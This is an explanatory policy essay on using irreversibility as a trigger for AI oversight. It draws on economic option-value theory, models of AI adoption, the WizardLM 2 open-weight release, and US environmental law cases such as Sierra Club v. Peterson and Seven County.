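# Irreversibility as a trigger for AI oversight: lessons from environmental law, medicine and finance

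## What does it mean for irreversibility to trigger oversight?

Many rules require closer scrutiny of a decision when nobody could undo its effects. A light check beforehand may be enough if people can correct a mistake later, but close scrutiny of an irreversible decision has to happen before anyone acts on it. Environmental law, medicine and financial regulation already apply this idea, and it now appears in proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Others concern AI agents, which use tools to do things like change files, send messages or make payments.

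In July 1972 the US Social Security Administration told a disabled worker named Eldridge that his benefits would end after that month. He sued, arguing that the Constitution gave him a right to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him in Mathews v. Eldridge, an opinion that the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. The Court reasoned in part that a worker who eventually wins receives every missed payment, so he stands to lose only the income in the meantime.

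In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. Microsoft could remove only its own copy. WizardLM 2 was an open-weight release, which means the developer published the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone could copy and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

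### Triggers and the work they do

A trigger is a condition that creates a duty of extra scrutiny as soon as it is met. A threshold is a numerical trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity is scrutinised more closely. The report argues that useful thresholds are a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

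Two kinds of trigger dominate the oversight of frontier models. A compute trigger depends on how much computation was used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities and its potential to cause harm. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP presents systemic risk. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, according to tests or assessors' judgment. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework in which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

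Irreversibility depends on what someone does with a model, whereas FLOP and test scores are properties of the model itself. A developer controls the weights while they stay on its own servers and loses that control when it publishes them, though the FLOP and test scores are unchanged. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set their capability triggers more conservatively for an open-weight release, because they cannot monitor use or withdraw access afterwards.

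Triggers differ in what they set off. The EU presumption classifies a model, and that classification brings duties. Other triggers require a review before the act. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency planning a project has to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" it would involve, although the statute lets the agency go ahead afterwards. A trigger can also impose a delay, as when a court finds that irreparable harm is likely and halts a project while the case continues. Other triggers require a company to notify an authority by a deadline after some event.

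Which of these measures is useful depends on timing. Prior review and delay work only before the point of commitment, the moment after which a decision can no longer be withdrawn in practice. A reporting clock usually starts later, so a report can help undo the act only if it arrives within the recovery window, the period during which reversal is still possible. For WizardLM 2, that window closed within hours. After that, a report could still have helped others prepare, but it could not have brought the model back. Microsoft's own rule correctly required the test before release, but the model was released without it.

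### Why the word needs a definition

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is permanent in some sense, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. If a government builds a highway in May, it can tear the highway up later, but it cannot change how the land was used in May. A narrow enough description therefore makes any act irreversible, so an oversight trigger that used the word literally would apply to every act.

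Scientists often rely on the word "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that relied on one of the two concepts and found that 74.7% gave no definition. They looked more briefly at 319 other articles that used the words only in passing, and 38.1% of these contained a warning. Scientists thus often use "irreversible" to raise an alarm, which is reasonable, but that usage is a poor basis for a legal duty. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, had already distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asked whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it.

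### Lost options and unique losses

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have one of two conceptions of irreversibility in mind. The economic conception concerns option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. On this view, an act is irreversible when it uses up something that nobody can recover, which removes the chance to decide later with better information. Many ordinary expenses qualify, such as advertising, factory improvements and office equipment that resells for far less than it cost, but opening a bank account or buying a bond does not. Precautions often qualify too, because money spent on cutting emissions usually can't be recovered either, so Sunstein speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

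The ethical conception concerns unique goods. When a species dies out or a wild river disappears, people lose something that neither money nor any other good can really replace. Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable. People trade them off all the time, and will pay only so much to protect a beach. But on this view their loss is different in kind from a cost, so a wasted advertising budget doesn't qualify, even if the money can never be recovered. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein applies both ideas to medicine and public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

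An act can be irreversible under one conception but not the other. If there were nothing more to learn about a forest's worth, waiting to fell it would have no option value, but felling it would still destroy something unique. Releasing WizardLM 2 destroyed nothing unique, but Microsoft lost the option of testing the model first and then withholding it. A rule based on unique losses would therefore not cover the release itself, only some of the harms that might follow from it, above all deaths. A rule based on lost options would cover the release, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary business spending unless it set a minimum level of seriousness.

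### What a usable definition has to fix

A definition that could support a legal duty might treat an outcome as irreversible if an equivalent state cannot be restored within a stated time, at a stated cost, by someone able to do it. Whoever writes the definition must decide what counts as equivalent, what limits to set on time and cost, and who counts as able to restore it.

The baseline has to be chosen first, because restoration needs a target. Among the definitions that Buhr and colleagues collected, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether the climate returns to its initial state, while Schwinger and colleagues (2022) compare it with the path it would have followed without a temporary excess of emissions. Similarly, restoring a database from last night's backup returns it to an earlier state, but not to the state it would have reached by this evening if no data had been lost.

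Deciding whether a change is reversible also requires deciding how closely the restored state must match the original. Schwinger and colleagues accept a result that falls within the natural variability of their comparison case. If a river's value lies in its origins and history, an artificial watercourse would not be an adequate replacement, however well it carried water. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, mentions that outsiders may never be able to tell whether a repair was sufficient.

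Whether a change is irreversible depends partly on what the recovery time is compared with. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) changed its definition between its fifth and sixth assessment reports. Under the older wording, a state is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took, while under the newer wording recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". If an AI agent deletes a database in one second and an engineer restores it in an hour, recovery takes 3,600 times as long as the damage. The deletion would therefore be irreversible under a rule modelled on the older wording, but not under one modelled on the newer wording, provided the owner can manage without the database for an hour. The newer wording still requires someone to choose the time scale. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish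 a political horizon of under 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000, and damage that lasts three centuries is irreversible only on the political horizon.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree because it depends on how much reversal would cost. Sunstein observes that even lost forests can grow back if someone pays for it. Sometimes "irreversible" means only that the people involved have judged a change too expensive to reverse. If a rule doesn't set a cost threshold in advance, whoever would have to pay for the reversal makes that judgement.

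Finally, whether damage is irreversible depends on who or what could repair it. Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. Yaron and colleagues (2010), writing about changes below the soil surface, also require that the damage resist human attempts at remediation. For software, only human or automated repair is relevant, and some firms are better able to do it than others. A firm with backups can restore the deleted database in an hour, but a firm without them loses it permanently.

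The two opening cases look like this on each point:

| | Stopped disability benefit | Published model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Payments as if they had never stopped | Weights in the developer's hands only |
| Closeness | Full arrears | No usable copy left elsewhere |
| Time | More than a year, in the 1970s | No foreseeable end |
| Cost | The arrears and the appeal | No known sum is enough |
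| By whom | The agency that stopped the payments | Nobody; each holder controls their own copy |

### Restoration and compensation

The left-hand column depends heavily on its second row. Back pay restores the missed payments, since one dollar is as good as another, but not whatever a household lost while it waited. LexPlug's case brief *Mathews v. Eldridge* notes from Justice Brennan's dissent that Eldridge's home went into foreclosure and his furniture was repossessed after the benefits ended. If the baseline is the family's situation and not its income, back pay is compensation, which makes up for a loss without bringing back the earlier state.

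The majority knew of this distinction. It agreed to hear the case partly because Eldridge had a plausible claim to an injury "not recompensable through retroactive payments". It also had to address the Court's earlier decision in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), which guaranteed a hearing before the government cuts off welfare because a recipient may lose the means to live while waiting. Later payments cannot make up for meals already missed. The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that other support was available, so the hardship while waiting would usually be smaller. The majority and dissent disagreed largely about what the government had to be able to restore.

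This affects when oversight has to happen. Where restoration is possible, or money is an adequate substitute, a remedy after the event can address much of the harm. In a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, the Supreme Court said that money damages can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, and that courts should therefore usually favour an injunction when such injury is likely.

### Speed, probability and severity

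Irreversible harm is easy to confuse with harm that is fast, likely or large. How quickly harm happens doesn't determine whether it can be undone. An agent can delete a database in a second, and an engineer can restore it. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

Irreversibility is also separate from probability. An agent that misfiles emails every day causes a near-certain harm that a user can reverse with a click. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the opposite case, an open-weight release. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical or for cyber risk. That is a reason to think grave misuse less likely, but the release still could not be retracted, and the card states that OpenAI would be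 unable to add mitigations or revoke access afterwards.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the separation into a formula. The expected harm from an agent's decision is the product of three factors:

EH = PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability that the agent takes a harmful action, SGH is the severity of the harm if it does, and BR is the "blast radius", or how widely the harm is felt. The model splits harm into a reversible and an irreversible part rather than treating irreversibility as a fourth factor. For the irreversible part, neither review (detecting harmful actions) nor the ability to undo harm can replace prevention, which means removing the agent's ability to cause the harm at all. Requiring a person to approve a payment before it leaves the account is arguably closer to prevention than to review.

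Severity is the hardest property to separate from irreversibility, but the two can differ. An outage that stops a national payment system for a day is severe, but it can end with every balance intact. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but Sunstein sees no case for special precautions against it. This difference matters when wording a rule. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement of environmental principles, refers to "serious or irreversible damage", which, read literally, covers the loss of a wisdom tooth. Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude the tooth, but it would also exclude the payment outage.

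A deeper objection, which Sunstein takes seriously, is that permanence may matter only because it makes a harm bigger. Two hundred deaths are worse than two hundred illnesses, and one can say so without mentioning irreversibility. If so, a trigger based on irreversibility would just be a severity trigger. Sunstein's reply relies on the economic conception of irreversibility. When regulators do not yet know how large or how likely a harm is, but expect to find out, keeping the decision open has value beyond the size of the harm. Sunstein had accordingly proposed two separate principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), one for paying to keep options open against irreversible harm and another for guarding against the worst case when it could be catastrophic.

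## Why treat a permanent harm differently from a reversible one of the same size?

If nobody can undo a choice, and better information will arrive, then waiting has a value that an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves out. A regulator who only added up the extra years of damage from a permanent harm would leave it out too. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this with a stretch of wild land that nobody could restore after development, and whose worth as wilderness nobody yet knew. Claude Henry made the same argument in 1974 and called it the "irreversibility effect".

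### A worked example

Suppose a company could deploy a new system today and earn 10. In the next period the system will bring either a gain of 40 or a loss of 60, with equal chance, and by then the company will know which. (The units could be millions of dollars, and the example ignores interest.)

If deployment is permanent, it is worth 10 + ½(40) − ½(60) = 0. An analyst who compared deploying now with never deploying would value both at zero.

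But the company can also wait, giving up the 10, and deploy only if it learns that the outcome will be good. Waiting is worth ½(40) + ½(0) = 20.

Now suppose the company can deploy today and withdraw the system if the news is bad. This option is worth 10 + ½(40) + ½(0) = 30. The threatened loss is 60, and equally likely, whether or not the company can withdraw. Reversible deployment is worth 30 more than permanent deployment because the company can act on bad news before the loss occurs.

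None of this forbids permanent deployment. If today's payoff rises from 10 to 35, permanent deployment is worth 25 and beats waiting:

| | Payoff today: 10 | Payoff today: 35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy permanently | 0 | 25 |
| Wait, then deploy only on good news | 20 | 20 |
| Deploy, then withdraw on bad news | 30 | 55 |

An irreversible deployment needs a larger payoff today to be justified. Permanent deployment beats waiting only if today's payoff is above 30. The analyst who left out the option of waiting would have approved it for any payoff above 10. If the company can withdraw, any positive payoff today is enough.

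The table also implies that spending money on being able to withdraw is more worthwhile when the payoff is too high to justify waiting. With a payoff of 10, the ability to withdraw adds 10 to the value of the company's best alternative, which is waiting. With a payoff of 35, it adds 30, because the best alternative is now permanent deployment.

### Quasi-option value

Economists call the missing quantity quasi-option value (QOV). Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it for a project that someone can start now or later but can never undo. Write x₁ = 0 for holding back in the first period, and x₂ = 0 or 1 for holding back or going ahead in the second. Payoffs in the two periods are u₁ and u₂, and θ stands for whatever is still unknown. Holding back today is then worth one of two amounts:

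V(learning) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

V(no learning) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

QOV = V(learning) − V(no learning)

"E" means the average over the possible values of θ, and "max" means picking the better x₂. The two lines differ only in the order of these operations. With learning, the decision-maker sees θ before picking x₂; otherwise, they must pick the x₂ with the best average across all values of θ. In the worked example, waiting is worth 20 with learning. Without learning, the company would get 0, because later deployment would average −10 and the company would decline it. The quasi-option value is the difference, 20.

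*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) uses a standard inequality to show that option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, can never be negative. Someone who can tailor a choice to the facts does at least as well on average as someone who can't. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a company that cared only about average outcomes can have reason to wait before making an irreversible choice.

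Traeger's decision rule is to go ahead now only if the project's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus a "simple option value", which is the worth of being able to start later even without learning anything. The simple option value is zero in the worked example, but it can be large. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) considers a widget factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 today. Next period the price will move to 300 or 100 with equal chance and stay there, and interest is 10%. Building now has an expected profit of 600, but waiting a period and building only if the price rises is worth 773. Of that, 545 is simple option value and only 227 is quasi-option value, so an investor who compared the quasi-option value alone with the 600 would build too early.

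The same paper argues that QOV has limited use in applied work and prefers a measure from finance, the value of waiting minus the value of the best now-or-never choice. For the factory, this is 773 − 600 = 173. Regulators will seldom have good enough numbers to calculate either measure, but they can often tell that a choice would be hard to undo and that useful evidence is due soon. This is a reason to use irreversibility as a trigger for closer study.

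### When waiting is worth nothing

The argument for waiting fails if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A chapter on quasi-option value by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists three necessary elements: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information. If the company in the example waited and learned nothing, waiting would be worth 0.

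Waiting for weak evidence can be worth nothing. Suppose the company uses the delay to run a safety test that is right 80% of the time. After a pass, deployment is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20. The system has an even chance of passing, so waiting for the test is worth half that, or 10. If the test is right only 60% of the time, deployment after a pass is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, so waiting is worth nothing. Whoever imposes a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and how it might change the decision.

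The argument also requires that people can learn about a technology without deploying it. The finance-framework paper explicitly assumes that information arrives in the second period regardless of what anyone did in the first. This is plausible for land, because ecologists can study a valley without flooding it, but less plausible for a technology whose effects depend on how millions of people use it.

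The prospect of learning more later does not always justify more caution today, even when the information is sure to arrive. The clearest results concern all-or-nothing choices, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when a developer can choose how much to build. If harm builds up gradually, the prospect of learning is a reason to keep exposure low now, since nobody can remove it later. But it also reduces the need for protection today, because people who know more later can adapt better.

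Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences. In a standard model, consumption today adds to a stock that may prove toxic. Expecting better information later justifies more restraint now only if doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by less than half. Many economic models assume a larger drop, so scientific uncertainty is not enough to justify stricter precaution. The case for precaution is much stronger when the choice is close to all-or-nothing, as with publishing a model's weights.

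### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

The first of Sunstein's two principles, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, turns the 1974 argument into advice that regulators should pay to keep options open, up to a limit. In the worked example, if the payoff today is 10, a regulator acting for everyone concerned should spend up to 20 to make the delay possible, on top of the 10 forgone by delaying. If the payoff is 35, the regulator should spend nothing.

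Sunstein defends the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, a separate idea, on different grounds. People tend to underrate the expected value of enormous losses. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits decades later. And regulators sometimes cannot assign any probability to the worst case, so they cannot calculate an expected value. Under those conditions, Sunstein thinks it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst outcome.

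Under the irreversibility principle, a regulator has reason to delay only if they expect to learn more, whereas the catastrophe principle might justify delay even if they don't. Felling a small old wood would be a modest permanent loss, not a catastrophe, but if a survey of its wildlife is due next spring, waiting for it is probably sensible. The Rio Declaration's wording doesn't separate the two principles. The distinction matters for AI oversight because a rule based on option value should lapse once the evidence has been gathered, while one based on fear of catastrophe may have to last as long as the danger does.

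### Delay can be irreversible too

Critics of precaution point out that waiting can do permanent harm too. If a regulator holds back a treatment that works, some patients die in the meantime, and approving it later doesn't bring them back. The same would be true of delaying an AI system that could have prevented deaths.

The calculation can account for this objection. The benefits that people lose during a delay are the payoff of 10 that the company gives up by waiting. If a full count of those losses raises the figure to 35, the company should deploy. But someone has to do that count, and a reviewer who looks only at the harms of deployment will wait too often.

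Precautions can also commit money permanently, as Sunstein noted of spending on emissions cuts. The OECD chapter gives the example of "dedicated" investment, meaning equipment, such as a fishing fleet, that its owner can't readily convert to another use. Both the harm and the precaution are then irreversible, so delaying the precaution has option value too. Suppose the company in the example had to spend 25 on a specialised test facility to learn anything. Waiting would then be worth −5, and the company would do better to deploy at once for 0.

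So the regulator has to compare how much would be lost by committing now on each side of a decision, not just show that one side is irreversible. This will often favour postponing a release over ordering a large investment, because a developer can end a postponement on any day. But the opportunity to deploy may not last. If there is a 50% chance that it will be gone by the next period, for instance because a rival has taken the market, waiting is worth 10 instead of 20. With today's payoff at 10, waiting still beats permanent deployment.

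### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

Economists have begun to use these ideas in models of AI adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, each sector that has adopted it has some probability, η, of being unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

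They assume that a disaster would do more damage than the new technology is worth. A planner should then switch a sector over only when

gain in output now > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would show itself, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck with the technology afterwards. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. Irreversibility is thus the only reason for delay in this model. However bad the disaster, a sector that can always switch back has nothing to gain by waiting.

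The delay is long with plausible-looking numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, the expected time before it occurs at 20 years, and η at one half. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of that probability, to about 8% after 20 years. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

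Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also means more harm if the technology can't be abandoned. And when future gains are very large, losing a few early years of them matters relatively little. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a tax on using the technology, which should be proportional to η for each sector, so that a sector twice as likely to get stuck pays twice as much, other things being equal. Another is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. The tax rises gradually with irreversibility, whereas a trigger would switch on at a threshold. But the tax requires an estimate of η for each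 sector, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values of their parameters. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

### Harms that only appear in use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows how much the optimal rate of adoption depends on it. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

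Gans therefore models learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. The results depend on whether the planner is an optimist, who expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average, or a pessimist, who expects the opposite. Compared with a world where nobody learns anything, the prospect of learning changes early adoption as follows:

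| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning only through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt later; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Optimists adopt later; pessimists don't change |

Suppose the harm would be three times the benefit and the planner weighs both periods equally. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below one third. If use reveals the harm and adoption is reversible, full adoption makes sense up to a probability of one half, because the planner can stop once the harm is revealed. If adoption is instead irreversible, full adoption makes sense only up to one fifth. Between one fifth and a little over one third, the planner should adopt in part.

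Learning by doing therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it leaves a strong case for starting small. In the worked example with a payoff of 10 today, waiting is worth 0 if the company can learn nothing without deploying. A permanent pilot at one tenth of full scale would yield 1 today and then gain 4 or lose 6. If the pilot reliably revealed which outcome was coming, the company could expand if the outcome was good and gain the other 36. That plan is worth 1 + ½(4 + 36) − ½(6) = 18, compared with 0 for deploying everywhere at once.

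Small pilots do much worse under Gans's learning rule. A pilot at one tenth of full scale would expose a harmful system only one time in ten. If nothing went wrong, the probability of harm would fall from 50% to just 47%, and expanding would still lose about 7 on average. The best permanent first step would be two thirds of full scale, worth only a little over 3. So the value of a staged release depends heavily on whether the harm would show up among a few users. A small pilot might quickly reveal that a system gives dangerous medical advice, but might miss that it slowly erodes students' motivation.

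In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that scales up a technology nobody can scale back down. The firm learns both from scaling and from the passage of time, takes more risk than society would like, and knows things the regulator doesn't. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a related result with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation, which they liken to regulatory sandboxes.

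The speed limit suits open-weight releases better than hosted services, because in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model a technology cannot be scaled back down, whereas a company can do that with a hosted service. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

They do comment on the best-known attempt to slow AI down, the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June 2026, they wrote that the call now seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence for that judgement, since in the worked example waiting is the better choice beforehand even though the system turns out well half the time. What people learned from scaling is better evidence, because a pause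 has option value only if they could have learned the same things without scaling.

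## How does environmental law act on irreversibility?

The United States put irreversibility into its environmental law four years before Arrow and Fisher worked out the value of waiting. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to report any resources a project would irreversibly commit. This is a duty to disclose, and NEPA lets an agency cause a permanent loss once it has reported it. Other environmental rules impose a duty to refrain, which forbids an irreversible step for a time or until a condition is met.

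### What an agency has to report

The current text of the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires an environmental impact statement for any major federal action with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. The action may be a federal agency's own project, or a permit, lease or grant for someone else's. The agency in charge usually writes the statement. It can let the company that wants the project write it under supervision, but must then evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for it. The agency in charge consults other agencies with relevant expertise and publishes the statement, which accompanies the proposal through the agency's review.

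An environmental impact statement under the US National Environmental Policy Act must cover the project's foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, a reasonable range of alternatives and the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity. It must also list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The Act doesn't define "irreversible" or "irretrievable". The Forest Service usually calls a commitment irreversible if it permanently uses up a resource, such as ore, and irretrievable if it gives up production for a period, such as the timber that would have grown where a road now runs.

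Congress added the word "Federal" in June 2023. Before then, the clause covered commitments of any resources, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*. Gravel2Gavel's *Summarizing Changes to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act (P.L. 118-5)*, a post on a law-firm blog, reads the amendment as narrowing the duty to federal resources. If so, an agency that permits a mine on private land could leave the ore and the private wetland above it out of its list of irreversible commitments. The agency would still have to describe the loss of the wetland as an environmental effect, but it would not have to identify the loss as permanent.

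Under this law, an agency must report irreversible effects in its full statement, but irreversibility does not itself trigger the statement. The agency must write one if the effects would be significant, even if they are temporary, and need not write one for a minor permanent loss. If the agency doesn't know whether the effects would be significant, the Act requires only a shorter environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to write the full statement. The agency need not commission new research unless it is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and its cost and duration are reasonable. That exception resembles the economists' condition that waiting has option value only if the new information could change the decision.

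Once the statement is finished, NEPA leaves the decision to the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that completing a review neither grants nor denies approval, which generally depends on other laws. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones. NEPA therefore lets an agency report that a dam would permanently destroy a valley and then build the dam. If the agency skips the report, opponents can sue, and a court can send the decision back to the agency.

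### Where the point of commitment lies

An environmental impact statement completed after a decision can't inform it, so courts have had to determine when a decision becomes final in practice. The clearest cases involve oil and gas leases.

In Sierra Club v. Peterson (1983), the federal government had leased national forest land in Idaho and Wyoming without a full environmental impact statement. It argued that signing a lease disturbs nothing, and that it could review the effects later, when a company applied to drill. But under some of the leases, the government could attach conditions to drilling but no longer forbid it. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that signing such a lease was the irreversible commitment. The government had to write the statement before signing, or keep the power to forbid drilling.

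Conner v. Burford (1988) applied the same test to leases on about 1.3 million acres of forest in Montana. Some leases had a "no surface occupancy" clause, which barred the company from using the surface unless the government later agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that these leases did not yet commit any resources and so needed no environmental impact statement, but that the leases without the clause did need one. The government objected that the effects of drilling could not be predicted before oil was found. The court thought the government still had to estimate those effects before giving up its power to refuse drilling.

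The two courts looked at legal power rather than physical change. Signing the leases did not alter the land, but it meant that a company with a right to drill could enforce that right against the government. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights gives up control in a similar way.

The Tenth Circuit took a different view in Park County Resource Council v. US Department of Agriculture (1987). It let the government issue a lease without a full environmental impact statement because drilling was still too speculative. The court gave more weight to how likely the harm was, while the courts in Peterson and Conner gave more weight to whether anyone would still be able to stop it.

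An agency can also commit itself by making a promise. In Metcalf v. Daley (2000), a federal agency signed an agreement to support the Makah Tribe's request to hunt grey whales before preparing an environmental assessment. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency had committed itself when it signed, and ordered a new assessment. The court doubted that officials who had already promised their support could judge the alternatives objectively.

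### How staging a project defeats review

A sponsor can also postpone review by dividing a project into stages. Suppose that a dam costs 100 and will bring benefits of 110, but will flood a valley worth 40. Nobody can recover money already spent, and the valley survives until the last stage. What a reviewer should recommend depends on when the review takes place:

| Spent before the review | Cost still to come | Value of finishing |
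| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | −30 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 50 |

Before work starts, the dam is not worth building. Once the sponsor has spent 80, an honest reviewer should recommend finishing it, even though the harm to the valley is unchanged and still avoidable. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith.

Courts have sometimes stopped agencies from splitting a project into parts and reviewing each separately. In Thomas v. Peterson (1985), the Forest Service had reviewed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. The Ninth Circuit ordered a single review of both, because the sales depended on the road and the road had no other purpose. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had issued regulations in 1978 that likewise required agencies to consider connected actions together and barred them from making a project look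 insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

A technology programme raises the same problem, because its early stages are only research. In Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission (1973), the government was developing a new type of nuclear reactor and had reviewed only individual test facilities. The court in Washington required a statement on the whole programme. To decide when such a statement is due, it considered how soon the technology was likely to be commercially viable, how much useful information was available, how severe the effects might be, and how far the programme was making irretrievable commitments and closing off options in the meantime. The Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing test in Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), holding that an agency must have a statement ready only when it makes an actual proposal. A programme can therefore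 become hard to stop before the duty applies.

Recent changes make splitting easier. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents challenged the approval of an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The lower court had faulted the environmental review for neglecting the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. Its opinion describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, courts owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and the agency did not have to consider other projects "separate in time or place" from the railway.

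The Court's reasoning is sensible for a railway regulator with no authority over oil wells. But if each agency reviews only its own part, perhaps no one ever reviews the whole commitment. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that the White House council has since told agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand". The leasing cases arguably still hold, because in those cases the same government grants the lease and rules on the drilling, on the same land.

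Seven County also weakened the remedy for an inadequate review. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court doesn't always have to suspend the approval while the agency corrects the review. If construction continues in the meantime, the corrected statement may come too late to affect the project.

The Council on Environmental Quality has also withdrawn its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, including the government-wide rules on connected actions. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the council's power to bind other agencies had rested on a 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The council removed the regulations by an interim rule in 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026. The statute still applies, but each agency now follows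 its own procedures.

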